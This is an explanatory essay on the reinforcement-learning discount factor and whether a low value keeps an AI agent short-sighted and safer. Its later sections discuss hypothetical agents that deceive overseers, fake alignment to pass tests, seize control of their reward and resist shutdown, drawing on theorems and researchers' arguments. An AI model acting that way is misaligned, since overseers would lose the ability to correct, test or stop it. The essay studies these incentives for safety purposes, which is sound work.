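# The discount factor as a limit on an AI agent's planning horizon, and whether it makes the agent safer

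## The discounted return and the weight of its tail

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from numerical rewards how to act. The discount factor, γ (gamma), sets how much a delayed reward counts relative to an immediate one. Designers choose a value of at least 0 and less than 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so a reward ten steps away has weight γ^10. When γ is low, rewards more than a few steps away have almost no weight, and the agent gains very little by planning for them. Adjusting γ therefore seems to control how far ahead an AI system plans, and perhaps how much trouble its planning can cause. How well it does so depends first on how much weight distant rewards keep, which can be calculated with simple algebra.

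### Agents, policies and value

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions drive motors, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from either a human supervisor or a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. An episode is a stretch of interaction, such as one game or one conversation, and training stops adding up rewards when it ends.

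Some tasks have no natural end, and then the plain sum of rewards can grow without limit, which leaves no way to compare two policies that both earn an infinite amount. Discounting repairs this. The discounted return is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by γ to the power of its delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, which has full weight. Discounting keeps the sum finite and also encourages the agent to reach its goals sooner, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. With γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at 15 steps away and 0.84 at 17. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the survey describes such an agent as completely myopic.

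Every term after the first contains at least one factor of γ. Taking that factor out leaves the return as it will stand one step later:

G_t = r_t + γG_{t+1}

The value of a state is the expected discounted return from that state onward, averaged over chance because the environment and the policy may both be random. It equals the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Many learning algorithms rely on this relation, since an agent with good value estimates never has to look explicitly more than one step ahead.

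If we apply the rule H times, the value of the present state equals the expected sum of the first H discounted rewards plus γ^H times the expected value of the state the agent has reached by then. The last term accounts for all rewards from step H onward.

### Adding up the weights

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step for ever. Its return is then just the sum of the weights:

S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

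Multiplying by γ shifts every term one place along:

γS = γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels every term except the leading 1, so S − γS = 1 and S = 1/(1−γ). The total weight on the future is 2 when γ is 0.5, 10 when γ is 0.9, and 100 when γ is 0.99.

The weight on everything from step H onward, the tail weight, takes one more line. Each of its terms contains γ^H, and with that factored out the original series reappears:

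γ^H + γ^(H+1) + γ^(H+2) + … = γ^H(1 + γ + γ² + …) = γ^H/(1−γ)

If no reward is larger than R in size, rewards from step H onward can change the return by at most Rγ^H/(1−γ). This bound can't be tightened in general, because an agent that receives R at every step from H onward reaches it exactly. The same expression bounds the error from replacing an infinite sum of rewards with a finite one. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cuts off its sums at step H and shows that, for signals between 0 and 1, the omitted part lies between 0 and γ^H/(1−γ). It also bounds the error in the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the policy. That bound shrinks a little more slowly than the tail weight γ^H, because it contains an extra factor of √(1 + H(1−γ)). At γ = 0.99 and H = 459 the factor is about 2.4, so a cut-off that drops 1% of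 the total weight allows a gradient error of about 2.4% of the bound at H = 0.

Without a cap on reward, the discounted sum may diverge. If γ = 0.5 and the reward doubles at every step, for example, the halving weight and the doubling reward cancel, so each step contributes the same amount and the tail never becomes small, however large H is. Leike assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and points out that this is a minor restriction if rewards are bounded at all, because multiplying all rewards by a positive factor or adding a constant to them leaves the best policy unchanged.

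*A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) instead caps value directly. If the discounted sum from every state lies between 0 and some V_max, then the part from step H onward, which is the last term of the unrolled rule above, lies between 0 and γ^H·V_max. This bound is sometimes far tighter than the one from a per-step cap. For example, an agent whose only reward is a 1 at the end of each episode has a V_max of 1, so its tail is worth at most γ^H. At γ = 0.99, the per-step cap alone would allow a tail a hundred times larger.

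The tail share is the tail weight divided by the total weight. The factor 1/(1−γ) cancels, leaving γ^H. This result doesn't require a cap on reward, because it depends only on the weights.

A tail with 1% of the weight may hold more or less than 1% of the return. Suppose a project gives no reward for 500 steps and then a reward of 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.99 its discounted return is about 0.66, all of it from a stretch of the future with less than 1% of the weight. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) measures how much reward an agent loses if it acts at random for a few steps, but simulates only the next h steps and so misses part of the loss. The expected fraction missed is γ^h, provided the average loss per step stays the same over time. The paper acknowledges this assumption as a limitation and suggests choosing h so large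 that γ^h shrinks any significant late reward to almost nothing.

### How long is the horizon?

No step exists at which a geometrically discounting agent stops counting rewards altogether, unless γ is 0. To speak of its horizon one has to choose a tail share ε small enough to ignore and find the first H for which γ^H ≤ ε. Taking logarithms gives H·ln γ ≤ ln ε. Since ln γ is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

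H ≥ ln ε / ln γ

Rounding the right-hand side up to a whole number gives the effective horizon. Leike defines the effective horizon for any discount function as the shortest stretch that contains all but a fraction ε of the remaining weight, and derives this formula for geometric discounting. Grushin and colleagues use the same formula to set the length of their simulations.

| γ | Total weight 1/(1−γ) | Effective horizon at ε = 1% | Tail weight beyond that horizon | Tail share beyond 1/(1−γ) steps |
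|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 steps | 0.016 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 steps | 0.097 | 34.9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 steps | 0.99 | 36.6% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,603 steps | 10.0 | 36.8% |

The horizon is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − γ), so a small increase in γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes it about ten times longer.

A tail that holds a small share of the total weight can still be large in absolute terms. At γ = 0.999, the 1% beyond step 4,603 can be worth as much as ten maximal rewards received immediately. Making the tail small in absolute terms requires a longer horizon. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, bringing the tail weight below 0.01 takes 917 steps, about twice the 459 in the table. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* accounts for this by using a horizon that grows with the logarithm of the ratio of V_max to the tolerated error.

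People often skip ε and quote 1/(1−γ) as the horizon. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), which trains a controller for an experimental type of combustion engine, gives the usual rule of thumb that at γ = 0.99 the agent takes roughly 100 future steps into account. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026) defines the effective horizon as 1/(1−γ), in the sense that a constant loss per period, discounted for ever, adds up to that many periods of undiscounted loss. This is correct, but it describes only the total weight, not how the weight is spread over time. The last column of the table shows the share of the weight that lies beyond this horizon. For γ of 0.9 or more, the share is between about 35% and 37%, and it approaches 1/e (36.8%) as γ approaches 1. The rule is fine as a rough guide to timescale, but it doesn't mean that the agent ignores later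 rewards, since they carry more than a third of the total weight.

Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, defines the effective horizon as the number of steps after which half the total discount weight remains (ε = 50%), and calls 1/(1−γ) the quasi-horizon. For γ = 0.95, the effective horizon is about 14 steps and the quasi-horizon is 20, and he concludes that such an agent will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. At ε = 1%, the same agent has an effective horizon of 90 steps. These figures are all correct, but they differ enough that an effective horizon should always be quoted with its ε.

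γ sets the horizon in steps, and a step can be any length of time. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with 0.1-second steps and γ = 0.95. The shorthand 1/(1−γ) puts that horizon at about 2 seconds (9 seconds at ε = 1%). With hour-long steps, the same γ gives 20 hours, or 90 at ε = 1%. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* fixes a window of physical time for its engine controller and adjusts γ to the step length so that 1/(1−γ) steps always fill the window. An agent that acts ten times as often needs a γ ten times closer to 1 to keep the same horizon in time.

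### A preference or a chance of survival

γ has two common interpretations, and *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) treats discounting as part of the problem itself in both. In the first, γ is a time preference, meaning a reward now is worth more than the same reward later, as economists have long assumed about money and consumption. In the second, γ is the probability that the interaction continues after each step, and 1−γ is the probability that something outside the agent's control ends it.

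The survival reading reproduces the discounted return G exactly. If the process continues past each step with probability γ, it is still running at step t with probability γ^t, and the agent collects that step's reward only if it is. The expected undiscounted total is therefore r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which is G. The process lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, which may be why the shorthand feels natural. But when γ is 0.9 or more, 35–37% of such processes last longer than average.

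Here too, the tail share γ^H is the probability of still being in operation at step H. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes drawing one random step T, where step t has probability (1−γ)γ^t, and checking the system's state at that step. It then shows that a system certain to stay within its limits until step m, and certain to fail at every step from m onward, passes this check with probability 1−γ^m. With γ = 0.99, a system that fails at every step from 459 onward still passes with a probability above 99%.

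Some writers think survival better explains the purpose of γ. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls it unsatisfactory to justify discounting only as a way to keep the sum finite, because that gives no insight into what γ means. It derives γ from a machine's lifetime instead. A plant with hourly steps and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years gets a γ of about 0.999998, which gives an effective horizon of about 258 years at ε = 1%. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) uses a hazard rate, meaning the rate of termination. A known and constant hazard rate λ corresponds to γ = e^(−λ), so a higher hazard means a lower γ, and γ approaches 1 as the hazard approaches zero.

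The two readings give the same numbers and therefore the same best policy, but a designer can be wrong about a survival chance, whereas a preference is the designer's to choose. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* also warns that a constant γ misdescribes cases in which termination depends on the state or the agent's actions. A designer who sets γ to 0.9 for an agent that will run for years makes it act as though every step had a 10% chance of being its last.

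### Why the agent sticks to its plans

Geometric discounting is also time-consistent, meaning that the plan that looks best now for some future situation still looks best when that situation arrives. This matters if γ is to limit an agent's planning in a predictable way.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, repeat the usual example from studies of human choice. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet 30 days later they would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. A geometric discounter never reverses its preference this way. It first compares 110γ^31 with 100γ^30, and 30 days later it compares 110γ with 100. The first pair is the second multiplied by γ^30, so it prefers the same option both times. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) states the general principle that, under geometric discounting, the relative weight of two future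 dates never changes as the agent approaches them. A hyperbolic discounter, which divides a reward by one plus a multiple of its delay, can reverse its preference. With delays in days and a multiple of 1, it first compares 110/32 with 100/31 and prefers to wait for the $110, but 30 days later it compares 110/2 with 100 and prefers the $100.

Geometric discounting is the only consistent choice among discount functions that depend on delay alone. Economists have known this since Robert Strotz's work in 1955, and Lattimore and Hutter prove a version for agents that act in steps. Let d(n) be the weight on a reward n steps away. Two rewards one step apart have weights d(n) and d(n+1) while they are distant, and d(0) and d(1) once the first is at hand. For the preference between them never to flip, the ratio d(n+1)/d(n) must be the same for every n. If that ratio is γ, then d(n) is γ^n times a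 constant. This result does not make geometric discounting a requirement of rationality, and Paul Samuelson, who introduced the model in 1937, stressed how arbitrary its assumptions were.

A planning window of fixed length that moves with the agent fails the test, sometimes badly. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent may cash in at any step, and the payoff rises the longer it waits: 1/2 at once, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two, and so on towards 1. An agent that gives equal weight to the present step and the next one, and none to later steps, compares 1/2 now with 2/3 next step and waits. It then compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again, and it continues this way for ever, receiving nothing. A geometric agent with γ = 0.9 calculates discounted payoffs of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583 for delays of zero to three steps, so it plans to cash in after two steps, and then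 does so.

This is a worst case. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth and rarely play worse for it, presumably because few games have such a payoff structure. They also prove that small departures from consistency do little harm, so cutting off a geometric discount at a great enough depth changes the agent's behaviour only slightly. A cut-off at a fixed date, unlike a moving window, is perfectly consistent. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) uses one for this reason, giving its agent a set lifetime after which nothing counts, but this requires somebody to know the lifetime in advance.

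The fixed date belongs to a wider family of discounts that attach weights to calendar dates instead of delays. Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent is time-consistent exactly when the weights it uses later are the weights it started with, up to a constant factor. The starting weights can be any summable list, and many such lists produce an agent whose horizon lengthens as it ages. Hutter gives the reward at step k a weight of 1/(k(k+1)). The weight remaining from step k onward is 1/k, so the tail share after a further h steps is k/(k+h), which falls to one half when h equals k. The agent therefore looks about as far ahead as it has already lived, and Hutter remarks that people seem to plan their lives in much the same way. At ε = 1%, the horizon is 99 times the agent's age. At step 1,000 that is 99,000 steps, while a geometric agent with γ = 0.99 would still have a horizon of 459.

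Leike tabulates horizons for several such functions. Power discounts like Hutter's give a horizon proportional to the agent's age, and an intermediate kind gives a horizon that grows roughly with the square root of age. Of these functions, only geometric and fixed-lifetime discounts keep the horizon bounded. A growing horizon appeals to theorists who want an agent that eventually learns to do well in any environment, and *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends one partly for that reason. Somebody hoping to keep an agent short-sighted would want a bounded horizon, because a growing one that was suitable on the agent's first day would be far too long a year later. Under geometric discounting, the horizon moves forward with the agent but does not lengthen.

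## The case for a low discount factor as a safety measure

Deceiving an overseer usually lowers an agent's reward at first and raises it only later, because the agent gets less from its ordinary task while it works out the deception and keeps it up. Gathering money, computing power or influence follows the same pattern. If γ is low enough, the later reward has almost no weight when the agent would have to start the scheme, so the agent does better to carry on with its task. Designers can use this argument without knowing what the agent would do with power or which human values its reward leaves out, which is part of its appeal.

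*Can time preferences make AI safe?*, a blog post, considers an agent that needs until time t₁ to conceive a deception and until t₂ to benefit from it. If the agent attaches no value to anything after a date between t₁ and t₂, it gains nothing from the deception. The post's example is an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, which might even describe the scheme to its operators if doing so brought it a reward before that date. The post proposes a fixed date after which utility drops to zero, rather than a low γ, but the same reasoning about costs and delays applies to geometric discounting, where we can quantify the effect.

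### The most an optimal agent will give up

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and R, and the agent is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected discounted return. For any policy π, we can split the return at step H:

V(π) = A(π) + B(π)

A(π) is the expected discounted reward over the first H steps, and B(π) is the expected discounted reward from step H onward. Call the agent's own policy π*. Because it is optimal,

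A(π*) + B(π*) ≥ A(π) + B(π)

and moving terms across gives

A(π) − A(π*) ≤ B(π*) − B(π)

The left-hand side is what the agent gives up over the first H steps by following π* instead of π. On the right, B(π*) can't exceed R times the tail weight, and B(π) can't fall below 0. Therefore

A(π) − A(π*) ≤ γ^H·R/(1−γ)

This holds for every π, including the policy that maximizes discounted reward over the first H steps and ignores later rewards. An optimal agent's discounted reward over those steps is therefore at most γ^H·R/(1−γ) below the maximum possible. This bound doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence, because a cleverer agent may find better schemes but still can't get more than R per step. If rewards can be as low as −R, the bound doubles, because the agent may then be avoiding later losses as well as pursuing later gains.

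With γ = 0.9 and a maximum reward of R = 1 per step, a payoff that starts after 50 steps justifies a sacrifice of at most 0.052, since 0.9^50 is about 0.00515 and 1/(1−γ) is 10. For a payoff that starts after 100 steps, the limit is 0.00027. The agent would sacrifice 0.052 only if it expected the maximum reward at every step from step 50 onward with the sacrifice, and no reward over those steps without it. Even then, it would not give up one full reward at the outset, because that reward is worth 1, about nineteen times the limit. An agent that already expects high rewards has less to gain. If its ordinary work will yield at least 0.8 per step anyway, it would give up at most about 0.01 for a payoff that starts after 50 steps.

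Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described the extreme payoff in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. He said that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner that could take over human infrastructure would probably do so. It would then set its own reward to the maximum and keep spending energy to make interruption less likely, because the probability of interruption never reaches zero. The bound covers this case, in which the agent receives reward R at every step forever. That payoff could justify an enormous sacrifice if γ is close to 1, but only 0.00027R if γ = 0.9 and the takeover needs 100 steps.

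At higher γ, the bound can fail to restrict the agent at all. With γ = 0.99 and a payoff after 50 steps, the ceiling is 60.5, but the rewards in those 50 steps are worth at most 39.5 in total, so the agent might give them all up. The bound restricts the agent only when less than half the total weight lies beyond step H. An optimal agent can therefore give up maximal rewards for up to 6 steps in a row at γ = 0.9, 68 steps at γ = 0.99 and 692 steps at γ = 0.999, if the payoff that follows is large enough.

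The agent also discounts the reward it would sacrifice. When γ is 0.9, a full reward at step 45 is worth only 0.0087 at step 0, so the agent can plan from the start to give it up for a large reward at step 50. But it won't give up much reward at step 0 for that later gain. A scheme whose preparation sacrifices a lot of reward early on is therefore much less attractive to the agent than one it can leave until the last few steps.

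The bound limits only how much reward an agent will give up for a scheme, so it doesn't exclude schemes that require giving up almost none. It also relies on the cap R staying fixed as the stakes grow, and it assumes that the agent maximises the discounted return. Training with a low γ may not produce such an agent.

### Power-seeking at different values of γ

Several theorems suggest that farsighted agents have more reason to avoid shutdown and seek power. The theorems make different assumptions about γ, and these differences matter when a low γ is used as a safeguard.

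Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask which actions would be optimal in a fixed environment with finitely many states if the rewards were different. They take any assignment of rewards to states and shuffle which state gets which reward. One action tends to be optimal over another if at least as many of the shuffled versions favour it as favour the other. They define a state's power as the best return the agent can get from there, averaged over many reward functions. They leave out the present reward and rescale the result so it stays finite as γ approaches 1.

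With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2 at every γ, because the agent receives the same randomly drawn reward at every step. A state where the agent can pick the better of two permanent positions has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. A third state has a power between these two. The agent there can stay put or visit one neighbour, but it can be at the neighbour only every other step. Its power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is 0.65 at γ = 0.1 and 0.59 at γ = 0.9. The restriction applies only from the second step onward, so it reduces a short-sighted agent's power only slightly.

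The paper's best-known result, that for most reward functions the optimal policy avoids shutdown, assumes γ = 1. At that value the agent maximises its average reward over an endless run and ignores any reward it collects before settling into a final state or loop. The agent can't leave a shutdown state, so shutdown offers only one possible average reward, while the rest of the environment may offer many. Turner and colleagues give the example of a Pac-Man player who will be killed by a ghost if they go left. Going left leads only to the "game over" screen, while other directions lead to thousands of possible end points. Most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's real score.

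The paper proves less for γ just below 1. Power changes continuously with γ, so an action that gains strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so at values close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave to future work whether optimal policies then tend to choose that action, and they only conjecture that such policies would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) shows one difficulty in extending the result to these values. However close γ is to 1, some reward function has an optimal policy that changes as γ rises further. For example, an agent choosing between a reward slightly below 1 now and a reward of exactly 1 one step later takes the smaller reward whenever it exceeds γ.

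Other results in the 2019 paper count against the safeguard because they hold at every γ from 0 to 1. If the futures open to the agent after one action include a copy of all the futures open after another, the first action tends to be optimal. When γ is strictly between 0 and 1 and the first action also offers extra options that would be best under some rewards, its advantage is strict in at least some cases. The paper acknowledges that these results require an unusually symmetrical environment, but where they apply, lowering γ to 0.1 will not reverse the tendency.

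Lowering γ does shrink it. Suppose that one action shuts the agent down and leaves it with a fixed reward x at every later step. The other leads along a corridor of H states to a junction, where the agent can choose the best of nine permanent states. Let every reward be an independent, uniform draw between 0 and 1. The corridor has a share 1 − γ^H of the weight and pays 1/2 on average, while the best of the nine permanent states has the remaining share γ^H and pays 9/10 on average. Carrying on is optimal when its weighted average reward exceeds x, and because x is uniform, the probability of this is simply the expected value of that average:

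(1 − γ^H)/2 + 9γ^H/10 = 0.5 + 0.4γ^H

With a corridor of 50 states, the probability that the agent favours avoiding shutdown is close to 0.9 as γ approaches 1, 0.74 at γ = 0.99, and 0.502 at γ = 0.9. The distant options raise this probability above 0.5 by an amount proportional to the tail share γ^H. At γ = 0.9 that amount is almost zero, so the agent is about as likely to favour shutdown as to avoid it.

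At γ = 0, only the reward in the next state matters. Turner proves that in a deterministic environment, with independent rewards drawn from the same distribution, every action is equally likely to be optimal, so the agent has no special reason to keep its options open. This makes the agent only modestly safe, because if one action leads to shutdown and nine others lead to nine different states, shutdown is optimal for only one reward draw in ten.

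Turner also identifies reward functions for which γ makes no difference. In a deterministic environment where one state gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0, taking the shortest route to that state is optimal at every γ strictly between 0 and 1, whether the route is 5 steps long or 500. This is consistent with the bound on sacrifice, since the agent gives up no reward on the way. A low γ restrains an agent only where nearer rewards compete with distant ones, so a designer who relies on it has to make sure that ordinary, harmless work is rewarded steadily.

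Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár proved a related theorem in 2023, which Thorstad restates and criticises in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). They begin with a reward function that makes shutdown optimal, then swap the rewards of the shutdown state and a state the agent can always return to. If γ is high enough, shutdown is no longer optimal after this swap. They then assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits what the agent saw in training, so functions that favour avoiding shutdown can greatly outnumber those that favour accepting it.

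Thorstad finds the assumption about training implausible. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because training included no albino snakes, and a model may likewise learn to honour shutdown requests in general. The same doubt applies to reading Turner and colleagues' counts as forecasts, and they point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The theorems are better evidence about incentives than about how often trained systems will act on them. If Thorstad is right, there is less danger for a low γ to remove.

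### Patience and the shutdown button

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, reasons from the agent's preferences instead of counting reward functions. He describes each possible future as a list of utilities, one per step, and the list ends if somebody presses the agent's shutdown button. He assumes that the agent can compare any two options, that its preferences are transitive and don't depend on what else is available, and that it cares only about the utilities and the time of shutdown. A minimally patient agent accepts, in at least one case, a loss of e at an earlier step for a gain of k times e later. It also turns down an early gain of e if that would lead to a large enough loss later, l times e.

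The proof compares two futures that are identical until the button is pressed, when one ends and the other continues. If the agent prefers to continue, then by patience it would rather lose e early and gain ke later than continue without that trade. By transitivity, it also prefers the trade to shutdown, so it will accept a loss now to avoid shutdown later. If it prefers shutdown, then by the same reasoning it will turn down an early gain to bring shutdown about. An indifferent agent will do either. Which preference an agent has depends on its goals and beliefs. Thorstad argues that an agent that cares about human preferences would treat a shutdown request as evidence that continuing risks harm, and that many such agents would then prefer to shut down.

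Thornley gives the example of an agent whose utility is the number of facts it discovers. To be of much use, the agent should prefer finding 101 facts at step 2 to finding 50 at step 1. But then it will also give up 50 facts at step 1 to prevent a shutdown at step 2, if doing so lets it find 101 facts at that step. More patient agents would give up more to prevent shutdown, which Thornley describes as a trade-off between patience and shutdownability.

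The theorem doesn't assume geometric discounting or any particular γ. For a geometric discounter, the trade in the example is worth making if 101γ > 50, which means γ above about 0.495. At γ = 0.1, the agent would need more than 500 facts at step 2 to give up 50 at step 1. Every γ above 0 satisfies minimal patience if the later gain can be large enough. With 50 steps between loss and gain at γ = 0.9, the gain has to be at least 194 times the loss. Thornley's theorem shows that a short-sighted agent may still give up some reward to influence the button. The bound on sacrifice, which requires a cap on reward, shows how small that amount is.

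Thornley thinks that training impatient agents with a time-discounted reward is promising. But he argues that each degree of impatience sacrifices some shutdownability or usefulness, because minimally patient agents are at best minimally useful. He thinks the key question is whether humans can ensure that manipulating the shutdown button actually requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

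With capped rewards, the bound shows how much lost reward would be enough to deter the agent from resisting shutdown. If the agent expects the shutdown button to be pressed in 100 steps and γ is 0.9, it will give up at most 0.00027 of discounted reward in advance to prevent this, so even slight obstacles would deter it. If it expects the press at the next step, H is 1 and the limit is 9, which is more than it can give up in one step. To bring that limit below 0.1, the designer would need a γ below about 0.09. A moderately low γ therefore protects well against long preparations to resist shutdown but poorly against resistance at the last moment.

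### Why the agent has no reason to raise its own γ

An agent that can rewrite its own code might seem likely to escape a low γ by raising it. If it truly discounts geometrically, it gains nothing by this. It judges the change as it judges any other action, by the discounted return at its present γ. Let π_γ be the policy that is optimal at its present γ and π_γ′ the policy it would follow after changing to γ′. By definition, no policy has a higher return at the present γ than π_γ, so

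V_γ(π_γ′) ≤ V_γ(π_γ)

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 in ten steps. The delayed reward is worth 0.70 to it, so it takes the 1. If it first raised its γ to 0.99, it would value the delayed reward at 1.81 and wait. But it decides whether to raise γ using its current γ of 0.9, by which waiting is worth 0.30 less than taking the 1 now, so it leaves γ alone.

Geometric discounting also removes another motive for an agent to rewrite itself. A hyperbolic discounter that foresees a reversal in its own preferences has a reason to rewrite itself before the reversal happens. This reason doesn't arise under geometric discounting, which is time-consistent, as the previous section described.

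Other parties can still give the agent a reason to raise γ. Operators might assign higher-reward tasks to agents that plan further ahead, or a trading partner might make deals only with patient agents. If the resulting rewards arrive soon enough, raising γ may be worthwhile even when the agent discounts them at its present γ.

The agent also has little reason to protect its γ against changes far in the future. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, it would give up at most 0.052 to prevent a change to γ 50 steps from now. This helps operators who want to correct the setting, but the agent also won't do much to stop an accident or an intruder from raising it. If the agent builds a program to act on its behalf, it has no reason to give the program a longer horizon than its own, and very little reason to check that the program's horizon stays short in the long run.

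### Rules aimed at long-term planning

Some researchers would limit planning horizons by law. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a policy article in *Science*, proposes that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", tightly control the resources needed to build them, and introduce mandatory reporting. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are among the co-authors.

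The article defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Reinforcement learners with long horizons are the central example. If people might withhold reward from such an agent, it has a strong incentive to remove them from the process when it gets the chance. Cohen and colleagues argue that testing is unlikely to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent. Cohen explained in the Center for AI Policy interview that an agent able to recognise a test would see that it must pass to be deployed, and would pretend to be aligned.

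When bad behaviour would earn an agent more reward during a test, pretending to be aligned means giving up that reward for a later payoff. An agent with a low enough γ has little reason to do this, so if it is inclined to seize reward improperly, it should tend to do so at the first opportunity, including in a test. Test results are therefore more informative about short-horizon agents, which gives regulators a reason to treat such agents differently.

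Cohen told the interviewer that some long-term planning agents could be harmless or even "magnificent", but nobody yet knows how to build them reliably. His proposed ban therefore applies only above a certain level of capability. Regulators would estimate that level from a list of dangerous abilities and the resources and training needed to produce them. Training compute could serve as a crude threshold. He would exempt systems that purely imitate humans, because he doesn't expect even very capable imitators to do radically superhuman things.

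The definition gives no number for a long time horizon. A regulator that set the limit through γ would also have to specify ε and the length of a step. A horizon of one week at ε = 1% corresponds to γ = 0.973 for an agent that acts once an hour, but to γ = 0.9999924 for an agent that acts every second. A single legal maximum for γ would therefore allow the slower agent to plan 3,600 times further ahead. A limit on the effective horizon in hours or days would avoid this.

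*Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents based on the sequences of actions they take autonomously. This restriction differs from a low γ, because an agent could run unsupervished for thousands of steps while optimizing only for the next ten rewards, and another could take a few actions to reach a goal years away.

In the abstract of a March 2026 talk, *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen lists myopia among several possible ways to stop reinforcement learners from seeking complete control over their reward, alongside imitating humans and planning pessimistically. All of these appear to reduce what a system can do, and he expects countries will need to coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom. If one developer shortened its agents' horizons and its competitors did not, only that developer's agents would lose some of their ability.

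## The case that training with a low discount factor does not produce a short-sighted agent

γ is a setting of the training algorithm. It determines how strongly each reward reinforces the actions that came before it, but the trained agent may weigh the future in some other way, and then the bound on sacrifice doesn't apply to it. Researchers therefore distinguish myopic training, in which only rewards that arrive at once or within a few steps reinforce an action, from a myopic agent, whose own decisions give little or no weight to later consequences. A low γ makes the training myopic, and it's a separate question whether the agent is myopic too.

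### Where γ enters the agent

Some programs compute the discounted return of each option before they act. They use γ in every decision, so the bound applies to them directly. Many modern agents instead use a neural network that turns a situation into an action, and training adjusts the network's parameters, θ. REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms of this kind, changes the parameters after each action by

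Δθ = α · G_t · ∇ ln π(a_t | s_t)

Here π(a_t | s_t) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, ∇ ln π is the direction of parameter change that makes that action more likely, and α sets the size of the change. The discount factor γ appears only in G_t, the discounted return that followed the action. After training, the formula is no longer used, and the network that remains does not contain γ.

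At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives fifty steps after an action adds only 0.005 to G_t, which is tiny compared with the ordinary variation in nearer rewards. Training therefore does almost nothing to encourage an action for its distant benefits, as the designer intended, or to discourage one for its distant harms. If an overseer discovers a deception after fifty steps and imposes a penalty of 1, the penalty lowers G_t by only 0.005. Other influences then largely determine the agent's attitude to distant events. A language model, for example, learns from human writing before any reinforcement learning starts, and much of that writing is about people who plan years ahead.

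Two policies can take the same actions throughout training even if one pursues only the next reward and the other pursues a goal a year away. The second earns reward now because this is the surest way to reach deployment with its goal intact. Both receive the same rewards, so training at any γ reinforces them equally. Low-γ training penalises a farsighted policy only when its plans reduce its near-term reward.

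The trained agent may not care about reward. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which deals with REINFORCE and similar algorithms, uses "reward optimizer" only for an agent that would reliably choose reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. If an agent that gets reward for eating pizza comes to want pizza instead, we know from γ how training discounted the reward, but not how much the agent values pizza next month.

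Training with a low discount factor may well make an agent short-sighted if it often presents choices between a small reward now and a larger one later. A farsighted policy will lose discounted return on these choices, so training should adjust the parameters that presumably control how far ahead the network looks. But the discount factor applies only to steps within an episode, and the algorithm doesn't specify how to treat the next episode. An agent whose actions in one episode affect later ones, as they can in the real world, might keep planning past the boundary.

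### Ngo's argument and Shah's reply

In 2020 the AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah debated what myopic training is good for. Ngo pointed out that if only immediate feedback reinforces an action, that feedback has to account for the action's later effects, or the agent won't learn to do anything useful in the long run. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary training, a supervisor can give a reward of 0 at first and a higher one later if the reply shows that the email was good. In myopic training, the supervisor has to judge the email straight away.

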